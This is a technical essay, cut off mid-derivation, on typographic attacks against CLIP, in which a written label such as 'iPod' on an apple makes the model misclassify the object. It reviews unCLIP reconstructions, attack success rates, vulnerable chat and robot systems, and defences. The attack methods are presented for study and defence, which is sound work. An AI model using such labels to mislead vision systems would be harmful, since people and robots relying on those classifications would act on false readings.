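# What DALL·E 2's reconstructions show about typographic attacks on CLIP

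## How a written label fools CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, published by OpenAI in early 2021, that measures how well a text fits a picture. Developers have used it to classify and search images, to steer image generators, and to process pictures in larger chat models. But if someone writes a word on a piece of paper and sticks the paper on an object, CLIP will often classify the photograph as whatever the word names. For example, it classifies an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call this well-known way of fooling CLIP a typographic attack.

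We can't tell much from CLIP's wrong answer about what went wrong inside the model. CLIP first condenses a picture into a list of numbers, then compares that list with the possible labels. The written word may remove the information about the apple from the list, or the information may still be there but not be enough for CLIP to choose "apple". In 2022, OpenAI researchers gave the list for an apple with a written label to unCLIP, the image generator behind DALL·E 2. It drew apples and never iPods, which seems to support the second explanation. How strongly it does so depends on how CLIP makes the list and uses it to choose a label.

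### Two encoders and one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. Since both kinds have the same length, one can treat them as arrows in a single space and ask how closely two of them point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

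$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

Before training, the two encoders have nothing to do with each other, and a picture of a dog is no closer to "dog" than to "tax return". OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet together with the texts that went with them, and trained both encoders at once in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the training program computes the similarity of every image to every text. That makes a table of more than a billion entries, and only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Training raises those and lowers the rest. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ as the embeddings of the $i$-th image and its text, each scaled to length 1, the program minimises

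$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].$$

The first term is small when an image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when a text is more similar to its own image than to the other images. The model learns the scale $s$ along with its other parameters. The formula contains only the similarities, so the loss goes down whether a photograph of a bakery matches its caption because of the bread in the window or because of the word "bakery" on the sign.

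### From similarity to a label

A trained CLIP can classify pictures into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a list of candidate labels, usually inside a short phrase such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds each one. CLIP then compares the image embedding $x$ with the label embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_K$ and converts the similarities into probabilities with a function called softmax:

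$$p(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(x,\,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,s\cos(x,\,y_j)}}.$$

CLIP's prediction is the label with the highest probability. Radford and colleagues' best model correctly classified 76.2% of images this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

The scale $s$ turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that. Similarities between real images and texts lie close together. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) used CLIP to identify objects for a simulated household robot, and measured similarities of 0.28 to 0.30 when the text named the object and 0.17 to 0.25 when it did not. If an image of an apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod", and those are the only two labels, then at a scale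 of 100 the gap of 0.08 makes "apple" $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as probable as "iPod". CLIP therefore gives "apple" a probability of 99.97%.

A note on the apple might make CLIP report "iPod" with 95% probability, which requires the similarity to "iPod" to exceed the similarity to "apple" by only 0.03. The similarity to "iPod" may have risen to 0.31 while the similarity to "apple" stayed at 0.28, or the similarity to "apple" may have dropped to 0.17 while the similarity to "iPod" stayed at 0.20. These figures are invented, but softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. A confident "iPod" is therefore compatible with an embedding that still matches "apple" as well as before, or with one that barely matches it.

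The robot experiment offers a hint about the first of these possibilities. Iranmanesh and Liu report that a sticker bearing the name of an object scored in the same range as the object itself, so written words can raise a similarity score, though a sticker lying on a table is a different case from an apple with a note on it. The stickers led the robot to pick up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, but Iranmanesh and Liu had added the CLIP component themselves because the robot's original object detector did not respond to writing.

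### The labelled apple

Researchers discovered the attack while studying what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. Each neuron produces one number, which goes up when the input has certain features. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons near the end of the image encoder that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the printed word "spider". A neuron for the colour yellow also responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon". The output of such a neuron alone does not show whether the picture contained the thing or its name.

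Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and he proposed attacking it with text. The team mislabelled ordinary objects by hand, and the apple with the "iPod" note became the best-known example. They also built an automatic version, which pasted a word onto ImageNet photographs in the same eight places each time. CLIP had classified one photograph as a chihuahua with a probability of 17.5%, but with "pizza" pasted onto it, CLIP classified it as a pizza with 83.7%. It classified a meerkat labelled "iPod" as an iPod with 95.5%. Four of the next five labels for the meerkat picture were weasel, hamster, meerkat and mongoose, with half a percent or less each, so some information about the animal had evidently reached the output.

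Goh and colleagues tested the attack systematically on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a mid-sized CLIP model, RN50x4. They counted an attack as a success if CLIP ranked the target category first, excluding images it had already put in that category. CLIP classified images with "trash" written on them as waste containers 95.4% of the time. The success rate was 62.2% for "shark" (great white shark), 46.5% for "meow" (Siamese cat) and 36.4% for three dollar signs (piggy bank). The writing changed only about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The researchers had searched for effective words, partly by checking which ones activated the relevant neurons, so the rates show how strong the attack can be but are a poor guide to how well a random word would work.

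"Trash" is not the name of the category "waste container", and "meow" is not the name of anything in ImageNet, so the model was responding to what the words mean and not just matching their spelling against a label. The success rates are for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to labelled photographs, using the image encoder's output as input. A linear probe doesn't use the text encoder, so the written word must have changed the image encoder's output enough to mislead a classifier that had learned its categories from ordinary photographs. The error therefore can't come entirely from the comparison with label texts. The test doesn't show how much information about the object remains in the image encoder's output.

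A written label can also help CLIP classify an image correctly. Two days after OpenAI announced the attack, Fort, in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Without these labels, CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly. With the correct name on each image, it classified all of them correctly.

Fort also tried to disrupt the stickers. In one case, a sticker had made CLIP misclassify a bird, and Fort slightly altered the pixels inside it to push CLIP toward the answer "ship". CLIP could still read the word, though less well, and the probability of "bird" rose. Fort interpreted this as the damage weakening the word's influence on the classification. The result is suggestive, but the altered image has its own embedding, so the higher probability of "bird" doesn't prove that the original embedding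 also represented the bird.

### Why CLIP learned to read

CLIP can read, in the sense that it gives a picture of a word an embedding close to that of the word itself. It wasn't deliberately trained to do this, but probably learned to because web pages are full of pictures that contain their own captions, such as book covers, posters, advertisements and slides. Recognizing the words in these pictures is an easy way to find the right text among the 32,768 in a training batch.

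In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat text from their images. They ran text-recognition software over almost two billion images in LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions from the web. About 55% of the images contained writing, and a third shared at least one word with their caption. Across the collection, 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% allowing for small misreadings by the software. CLIP's similarity scores depended on this writing. The average similarity between images containing text and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when the researchers painted over the text. It fell only to 0.326 when they instead painted over areas copied from the text layout of other images.

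OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection from LAION-2B, whose creators used OpenAI's model to remove pairs with a similarity below 0.28. If CLIP gives higher similarity scores to pictures that spell out their captions, a collection filtered this way will contain too many of them. The 55% is therefore probably not a fair estimate for the original CLIP's training data. But Lin and colleagues also trained new models on different selections from LAION-2B, and those trained on images that repeated their captions became good at spotting text and lost most of their ability to classify pictures.

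*Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Apple, offers better evidence on the cause. The group used 1.1 billion image-text pairs from sources other than LAION-2B and found text in about 40% of the images. They trained one model on all the pairs and another, with the same design and number of training steps, only on pairs whose images had no detected text. They then wrote a misleading word on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's evaluation set, choosing for each category the name of the one that CLIP most easily confuses it with. The model trained on everything classified 35.73% of these images correctly. The other model classified 68.78% correctly, close to its 70.77% on the clean images. A model can apparently learn to recognise objects well without learning to read, and written labels then have little effect on it. However, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that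 such a model may be of no use for pictures in which the text matters.

### How exposed models are now

The broadest measurement comes from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with a handwritten sticky note beside the object. Each model has to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, and its accuracy is the share of photographs for which it chooses the object. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the words blanked out. OpenAI's original models did much worse. ViT-L/14 fell from 99.14% to 40.14%, so it chose the word more often than the object. Large chat models that accept images held up better. GPT-4o lost about 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, but neither is recent any more, and smaller chat models remain easy to fool.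 *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models with seven to eight billion parameters on 600 questions about pictures, and misleading words lowered their average accuracy from 88.92% to 57.08%. Blurring the words, rotating them or changing the font raised it only to 64.64%. Deleting them, or replacing them with something neutral or meaningless, raised it to 86.57%, so most of the damage came from what the words meant and very little from the presence of writing in the picture.

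## What Ramesh et al. did and found

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes unCLIP, which OpenAI built to generate pictures from captions. Because unCLIP works through CLIP, the researchers needed a network that could turn a CLIP embedding back into a picture. They could also give this network the embedding of a picture that CLIP misclassifies and see what it produced. They did this for the labelled apple in one figure and one paragraph of the paper, which is mostly about generating images.

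### The parts of unCLIP

Ramesh and colleagues first trained a new CLIP model on about 650 million images, drawing equally on the datasets used for the original CLIP and the first DALL·E. Its image encoder, a ViT-H/16, is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It divides a 256×256-pixel picture into squares of 16×16 pixels, processes them in 32 layers, and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers. The researchers then froze the CLIP model so that training the decoder could not change the embeddings.

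The next part is the prior, which produces an image embedding from a caption. From here on, $x$ stands for a picture, $y$ for its caption and $z_i$ for its image embedding (the $i$ is short for "image"). The complete generator is then

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\,P(z_i \mid y),$$

where the prior supplies the second factor and the decoder the first. Someone who already has a picture doesn't need the prior, because the image encoder computes $z_i$ directly. Errors in the prior therefore have no bearing on the apple.

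The decoder has 3.5 billion parameters and is based on GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator. The embedding is combined with the signal that indicates how noisy the current picture is, and is also turned into four extra tokens that sit next to those of the caption. Ramesh and colleagues kept GLIDE's caption input, hoping it would supply aspects of language that CLIP misses, but found it helped little. During training they removed the caption half the time and blanked out the embedding 10% of the time, so the decoder can work without either. They trained it only on the DALL·E collection of about 250 million images, because adding the noisier CLIP collection had made the pictures worse.

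The decoder produces 64×64-pixel pictures. Two further diffusion models enlarge them, first to 256×256 and then to 1024×1024. These models use the smaller picture but not the caption, which brought no benefit at this stage. So whether the result is an apple or an iPod is practically settled in the 64×64 picture.

DALL·E 2 was the first deployment of this design, but OpenAI trained a separate production version of unCLIP with a modified architecture, using a larger dataset filtered for quality and safety. The paper's experiments used the research models except where the researchers noted otherwise, and they noted no exception for the apple.

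### From noise to a picture and back

Like most image generators of its time, the decoder is a diffusion model: it learns to remove noise. For training, the program takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the mixture runs from a nearly clean picture to $x_T$, which is nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the embedding $z_i$, and learns to estimate the noise. Its estimate $\hat\epsilon$ also yields an estimate of the clean picture:

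$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

When the noise is heavy, the mixture contains hardly any information about the picture, and a good estimate has to rely on the embedding.

To draw something new, the decoder starts from noise and removes it step by step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), described a family of procedures for taking each step:

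$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t,$$

$$\sigma_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}.$$

The last term in the first equation adds random noise $\epsilon_t$ at each step, and $\eta$ controls how much. At $\eta = 0$ the decoder adds none, so the same embedding and starting noise always produce the same picture. At $\eta = 1$ the procedure is ordinary diffusion sampling.

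Without fresh noise, one can also run the process in the other direction, from an existing picture to the starting noise that would lead to it. This is DDIM inversion. At each step the network estimates the noise in $x_t$, and the program mixes the clean estimate with a slightly larger share of that noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The result is approximate, since an exact reversal would need the noise estimate for $x_{t+1}$, which the program hasn't computed yet. The difference hardly matters when the steps are small. When Song and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 images to noise and back, the mean squared error (with pixel values from 0 to 1) fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500.

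Ramesh and colleagues used the inversion procedure from Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). That procedure had produced almost perfect copies of real photographs, but only roughly similar ones under strong guidance, a technique that amplifies the influence of a label or other input on the picture. In unCLIP, the decoder receives the image's embedding $z_i$ throughout the inversion. Each source image is then encoded as $z_i$ and the starting noise $x_T$, which together allow the decoder to reproduce the image accurately.

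### Why decode an embedding at all

We can learn little about CLIP from an accurate copy, because the decoder makes it from both the CLIP embedding $z_i$ and the starting noise $x_T$. The embedding has 1,024 numbers. The noise has as many as the decoder's picture, which has three colour values per pixel, or 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 in total. Ramesh et al. describe $z_i$ as holding the aspects of the image that CLIP recognises and $x_T$ as holding everything else the decoder needs for the copy.

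To see what the embedding contributes, Ramesh et al. set $\eta$ above 0 and draw several pictures, which they call variations, from the same pair of codes. Fresh noise makes the variations differ from the source and from each other, while the embedding stays fixed and guides every step. They argue that as $\eta$ rises, the variations reveal which features the embedding captured, because those persist while the features it lost change. In their examples, variations of a painting keep a clock and the surrealist style, and variations of a logo keep its overlapping strokes and colour gradients, but less essential details change.

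This lets researchers use the decoder to inspect CLIP without a list of labels. A classification can only rank the labels that the user thought of, whereas a decoded picture can contain anything the decoder can draw. On a slide in NYU's undated lecture *Text to Image models*, Ramesh lists four reasons for using CLIP, one of which is that inverting its representations lets researchers see what is happening when it makes "stupid mistakes".

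### The apple comes back

The typographic attack was already known from the work of Goh and colleagues a year earlier, and Ramesh and colleagues used it as an example of such a mistake. Their CLIP model chose between three labels, "Granny Smith" (a variety of green apple), "iPod" and "pizza". It gave these probabilities:

| Picture | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain apple | 100% | 0% | 0% |
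| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

The "iPod" label attack succeeded almost completely. CLIP classified the unlabelled apple as "Granny Smith" with near certainty, but adding the label made "iPod" about 5,000 times as probable as "Granny Smith" among the candidate captions. When the researchers gave the decoder the embedding of the labelled apple, however, it still drew apples "with high probability" and, they report, never drew an iPod. They found both results surprising and the second more notable.

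The two probabilities in this finding measure different things. The 0.02% is CLIP's output for one picture and three labels, and CLIP would compute the same figure every time. The "high probability" of apples refers to how often they appear when the decoder generates pictures repeatedly with different random noise. If the decoder had followed the classification, nearly all of its pictures would have shown iPods.

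The "pizza" attack failed. CLIP still gave "Granny Smith" a much higher probability, and the word only raised the probability of "pizza" from 0 to 5.66%. Ramesh and colleagues remark that their model is slightly less susceptible to this attack than the ones Goh and colleagues had examined. They don't explain why, and their model differed from the earlier ones in its design and its training images. Apples decoded from the "pizza" picture would be unsurprising, since CLIP had classified that picture correctly, so only the "iPod" picture provides evidence that an apple can survive a successful attack.

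### What the paper leaves out

Ramesh and colleagues don't say how many pictures the decoder generated from the "iPod" embedding, or what share of them showed apples. Without a count, "never" is hard to interpret. If they looked at 10 independent samples and found no iPod, the true rate of iPods could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With 100 samples, the limit would be about 3%. "High probability" is vaguer still, and leaves open what the decoder generated in the remaining cases.

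The experiment also covers just one kind of object. Apples are common, with a simple shape and a distinctive colour, and the result might not carry over to objects that are harder to recognise or draw. The researchers don't report decoding a photograph of a real iPod with the same settings. That would have shown how readily the decoder draws an iPod when given the embedding of one, which matters because the finding is about the absence of iPods. They also don't discuss what happened to the written word in the variations.

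For their other experiments, Ramesh et al. usually say where the starting noise came from. They drew it at random when they blended two pictures, and computed it from the source image when they edited a picture according to a text. For the apple, they only call the results variations, which by their definition means using noise computed from the source image, with $\eta$ above 0. The slides in NYU's lecture describe variations as keeping $z_i$ fixed and varying $x_T$, which sounds more like fresh starting noise. If the noise came from the labelled picture, some information about the apple could have reached the decoder without passing through the embedding. How much would depend partly on $\eta$, but Ramesh et al. don't give its value for this figure.

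It is also unclear whether the decoder received a caption, since captions are optional and Ramesh et al. don't say whether they used one. CREATIS Myriad's *DALL-E 2 explained* (2023), a technical summary of the paper, describes variations as made without a caption. This is the natural reading, because a caption mentioning an apple would defeat the purpose of the test.

These gaps are unsurprising in a paper whose main subject was a new image generator. Ramesh et al. presented the apple as an example of what one could do with the decoder, which didn't require error bars. Later readers would need them to use the apple as evidence about how CLIP represents attacked images in general.

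### Decoding part of an embedding

In the same section, Ramesh and colleagues also examine embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. For this CLIP model, the first 319 of the 1,024 directions preserve nearly all the information, and embeddings rebuilt from them have an average error of less than 1%. Ramesh and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings of a few pictures from the first 20 directions, then from 30, 40 and so on up to 320, and decoded each version with the same random seed.

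The first directions were enough to determine roughly what kinds of objects were in the scene, and later ones added their exact shapes. In one case, the early versions seemed to encode food and perhaps a container, and only the later ones encoded tomatoes and a bottle specifically. So the decoder responds to coarse information about objects even when the embedding lacks much of the fine detail. Ramesh et al. don't report trying this on the labelled apple, which could have shown whether the fruit or the word dominates the leading directions.

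## The case that CLIP still represents the apple

The apples that unCLIP drew fit an explanation that Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, had proposed a year earlier. CLIP's embedding of the labelled apple may represent both the fruit and the note, and the wrong answer may come only from the list of labels. The list includes "Granny Smith" and "iPod", but not "an apple with a note saying 'iPod'". Each of those two labels fits only part of the picture, so either answer leaves out the rest.

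### Better captions

Shah raised this possibility in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI alignment research, when discussing the work of Goh and colleagues. Shah pointed out that CLIP was in effect completing the caption "an image of ..." with a single class name, so it might "know" about the apple and the paper without being able to show it. Shah therefore warned against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod", which seemed too strong given the evidence at the time.

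The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the question was already settled, since CLIP does tell the two apart when the captions are good enough. Branwen added that single class names are poor descriptions even without an attack. The ImageNet class "crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", a class in a collection of pet photographs, could mean a dog or an athlete. To show that better prompts help, Branwen linked to a Twitter thread and a YouTube video in which they made the attack much weaker. Shah was convinced, but this evidence is anecdotal, because anyone who tries enough prompts on a few pictures will find some that give the right answer.

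*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more systematically. The researchers took 500 ImageNet photographs and printed the name of a random wrong category on each. For a cat with "dog" printed on it, CLIP first chose between a caption for a cat and one for a dog. The researchers then added two captions that mentioned the writing, one for a cat with the word "dog" on it and one for a dog with the same word on it. The longer list improved the results by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and by 58% for a larger one. Each model used the same pictures and image encoder both times, so the image embeddings were also the same.

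The added captions work because both mention the written word, so the writing supports them about equally and the choice between them depends on the animal. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the image encoder extracts complete information, but their test only shows that many attacked embeddings contain enough to distinguish the right object from one wrong one. CLIP may also score the correct caption higher simply because it sounds more natural, since people rarely describe a picture as a dog with the word "dog" on it. A fifth caption, such as one for a horse with the word "dog" on it, would have helped to rule this out.

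### How close the choice was

A probability of 0.02% for "Granny Smith" sounds as if hardly any trace of the apple was left. But softmax exaggerates small differences, and one can work backwards from the probabilities to the similarities. Dividing the probability of one label by that of another cancels the denominator, which gives

$$\cos(x, y_{\text{iPod}}) - \cos(x, y_{\text{apple}}) = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{p(\text{iPod})}{p(\text{apple})} = \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{0.9998}{0.0002} \approx \frac{8.5}{s}.$$

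Ramesh and colleagues don't give the scale $s$ for their CLIP model. If it was 100, the cap that Radford and colleagues had set for the original models, the cosine similarity for "iPod" was only about 0.085 higher than for "Granny Smith". At a scale of 50, the difference would be 0.17. For the apple labelled "pizza", "Granny Smith" was ahead by about 0.028 at a scale of 100. These two margins have opposite signs but are only about 0.11 apart, even though the first attack succeeded almost completely and the second clearly failed.

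These differences are larger than they look. In Iranmanesh and Liu's robot experiment, texts that named the object scored at most 0.13 higher than texts that didn't. CLIP gave the plain apple 100% for "Granny Smith" and 0% for "iPod", and if these figures are rounded to two decimals, "Granny Smith" was ahead by at least 0.099. The note therefore raised the score of "iPod" relative to "Granny Smith" by at least 0.18.

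The note could have produced the 0.02% by raising the similarity to "iPod", lowering the similarity to "Granny Smith", or both. So the 0.02% doesn't measure how much of the apple is left in the embedding, and it isn't evidence for or against Shah's explanation.

### What the decoder has to tell apart

With three labels, CLIP's answer depends only on the embedding's similarity to each label. Two pictures can have the same three similarities but differ in everything else recorded in the embedding's 1,024 numbers, all of which the decoder receives.

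If the note had given the apple the same embedding as a photograph of a real iPod, the decoder would have received the same input for both pictures and drawn iPods equally often for each. If it draws apples for the labelled apple and iPods for the real iPod, the two embeddings must differ in a way related to the object. This reasoning holds only if the decoder received nothing about the picture except the embedding and can draw an iPod from an iPod's embedding. Ramesh and colleagues confirm neither condition.

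Separate evidence indicates that CLIP's image encoder treats a written name differently from the thing it names. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) left out the text encoder and compared photographs with pictures of words on a white background. CLIP matched ImageNet photographs to the picture of the correct category name 10.58% of the time, about a hundred times better than chance. When the labels were ordinary text, it was right 56.72% of the time. A picture of the word "iPod" and a picture of an iPod thus have related but far from interchangeable embeddings. The embedding of an apple labelled "iPod" can therefore move towards that of the written word without ending up among those of actual iPods.

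### Object and word in one embedding

Materzyńska and colleagues also looked for the object and the word in the same embedding. They added a random string to ImageNet photographs, using English words for half and nonsense for the other half, then searched about 20,000 candidates with each altered photograph's embedding. This search found the original photograph about 90% of the time, whether the string was a word or nonsense. It found a plain picture of the string 98.87% of the time for real words and 95.64% for nonsense.

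Finding the original photograph is easier than recognising the object in it, since the two versions also share their background, colours and composition. The search therefore shows that much of the picture's embedding survives the writing, but it doesn't show that the information about the object does. Classification suffered much more, with the share of photographs that CLIP classified correctly falling from 56.72% to 33.04%. The forced choice between object and word can't easily explain this drop, because the strings were random and seldom named any of the 1,000 categories. The writing may have covered part of the object, or made the photographs look more like categories that usually contain text, such as book jackets, but some of the drop may well have come from damage to the representation of the object.

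The researchers then tried to separate the two kinds of information. They trained a matrix $W$ that reduces an embedding from 512 numbers to 256. Training drew the embedding of each altered photograph closer to that of the original and pushed it away from that of the written string. A penalty,

$$R(W) = \lVert I - WW^{\mathsf T} \rVert,$$

kept the matrix close to an orthogonal projection, which discards some directions of the embedding and leaves lengths and angles within the rest unchanged. A second matrix, trained for the opposite purpose, keeps only 64 numbers. The results for real words were as follows:

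| Embedding | Finds the original photograph | Finds the picture of the word | Correct class, no text | Correct class, text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (512 numbers) | 89.97% | 98.87% | 56.72% | 33.04% |
| Trained to drop writing (256) | 97.84% | 9.14% | 50.37% | 40.62% |
| Trained to keep writing (64) | 1.21% | 99.55% | 0.19% | 0.13% |

(The classification figures cover words and nonsense together.) In the third row, 64 numbers are enough to identify the word almost every time but contain almost no information about the rest of the picture. CLIP evidently stores much of the text it reads in separate directions. The separation isn't perfect. Removing the writing from CLIP's representation reduced the accuracy lost to added text from about 24 percentage points to 10, but it also made CLIP worse at classifying photographs without any text.

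Materzyńska and colleagues then tested the first matrix on real attacks, using 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them without the projection and 77.2% with it, even though the matrix had been trained only on computer-rendered text. The projection uses only the embeddings, so it can't restore details the image encoder has lost. So in at least 27.8% of the photographs, the embedding contained enough information to identify the object even though CLIP got it wrong. This is the best direct evidence for Shah's explanation, and unlike the apple experiment, it is quantitative.

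*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides further support with linear probes. Goh and colleagues had trained their probes on ordinary photographs, and written words misled those probes. Hufe and colleagues instead trained theirs on attacked photographs, with one probe for the object and another for the word at each layer of several CLIP models. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every model. Its accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the layers, whereas the object probe's accuracy rose gradually throughout. If the word simply overwrote the object, the object probe should have become less accurate as the word probe improved.

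### Changing only the labels

If the embedding still contains the object, it should be possible to get the right answer by changing only the label texts. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) does this by placing one artificial word before every class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". [DP] stands for a vector that the text encoder processes like any other word. Training adjusts only this vector and leaves both encoders frozen.

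For each training photograph, let $x$ be the embedding of the clean version and $\bar{x}$ that of a version with a wrong class name written on it. With $p$ for the probabilities under the ordinary labels and $p_{\text{DP}}$ for those under the labels with the prefix, training minimises

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(\text{object} \mid \bar{x}) + 3\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

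The first term rewards identifying the correct object in the attacked photograph. The second penalizes changes the prefix makes to CLIP's predictions on the clean photograph, which keeps the class names from losing their meaning. Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix on 100 ImageNet categories and used it unchanged on other datasets. Across three collections of real attack photographs, average accuracy rose from 46.82% to 64.52%. On ten datasets with computer-added text, it rose from 34.59% to 44.20%, and on the clean versions of those ten it fell only from 61.55% to 60.91%.

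Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, repeated the test in a comparison with defences that intervene in the image encoder. These are the averages for five CLIP models:

| Test set | Ordinary labels | With Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangling (the photographs of Materzyńska and colleagues) | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| PAINT (everyday objects with sticky notes) | 55.1% | 67.8% |
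| RTA-100 (1,000 attacked images in 100 categories) | 55.1% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D (words inserted by an image editor) | 57.7% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-100 without an attack | 81.5% | 81.4% |

The prefix doesn't change the image embeddings, so every error it corrects was an error in the comparison with the labels. On the Disentangling photographs, it corrected at least 22% of the answers. The prefix is a vector trained on 100 categories, so it can't simply store the answers for all the other objects. It must move the labels in some general way that reduces the influence of the written word.

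On Azuma and Matsui's computer-made attacks, the prefix recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the writing. For the images CLIP still misclassified, the embedding may no longer represent the object, or a single vector may be too crude to recover it.

### Reading the picture in a mirror

*CLIP in Mirror*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, relies on the fact that an apple still looks like an apple in a mirror but most words become unreadable. Its method, MirrorCLIP, needs no training. It embeds both the picture and its mirror image and compares the signs of the 512 numbers in each embedding. A number that changes sign probably relates to writing, so MirrorCLIP classifies the object using the numbers that keep their sign, together with the embedding of the mirror image. This raised average accuracy on three collections of real attack photographs from 47.42% to 68.69%.

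MirrorCLIP also works on finished embeddings, but it is weaker evidence than the prefix because the image encoder is given a mirrored copy of the picture, in which the word is scrambled. On 13 datasets of attacked images, average accuracy was 37.56% with the ordinary embedding and 55.97% with the mirror image's embedding alone. The more relevant test used the original embedding, with the numbers that changed sign in the mirror image's embedding set to zero. Accuracy still rose to 45.97%, even though the mirror image was used only to choose which numbers to delete.

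Wang and colleagues also decoded attacked embeddings with Stable unCLIP, an image generator that, like the decoder of Ramesh and colleagues, draws variations of a picture from its CLIP embedding. With an empty caption, an apple labelled "earphones" produced the logo of the company Apple and some meaningless lettering, and a cat labelled "dog" produced a mixture of a cat's and a dog's face. These embeddings clearly encoded both the object and the word. But the dog's features in the second picture came from the writing alone, an effect that Ramesh and colleagues report never seeing with the iPod.

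## The case that the reconstructions prove less

The apples unCLIP drew may not have come from CLIP's embedding, because the decoder also received starting noise that could have carried the apple. The absence of iPods is weaker evidence than it seems, since a decoder can leave out things that the embedding contains. Other generators have apparently turned written words into objects, and experiments inside the image encoder show that a written word changes the embedding.

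### The apple in the noise

If the apple pictures were variations as Ramesh and colleagues define them, their starting noise came from the source photograph. At $\eta = 0$ the decoder would have copied that photograph, including the apple. It would do so with any embedding, even one that contained nothing about apples, as long as it received the same embedding when computing the noise and when removing it.

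When $\eta$ is above 0, the decoder replaces some of the old noise with new noise at every step, which weakens this route. One can estimate by how much. In the DDIM formula, the noise in $x_{t-1}$ has a variance of $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, of which $\sigma_t^2$ is new, so each step keeps a share of $1-\sigma_t^2/(1-\alpha_{t-1})$ of the old noise. Multiplying these shares over many small steps cancels most of the terms. The share of the starting noise that remains at step $t$ is then

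$$R_t \approx \left[\frac{\alpha_T\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t\,(1-\alpha_T)}\right]^{\eta^2}.$$

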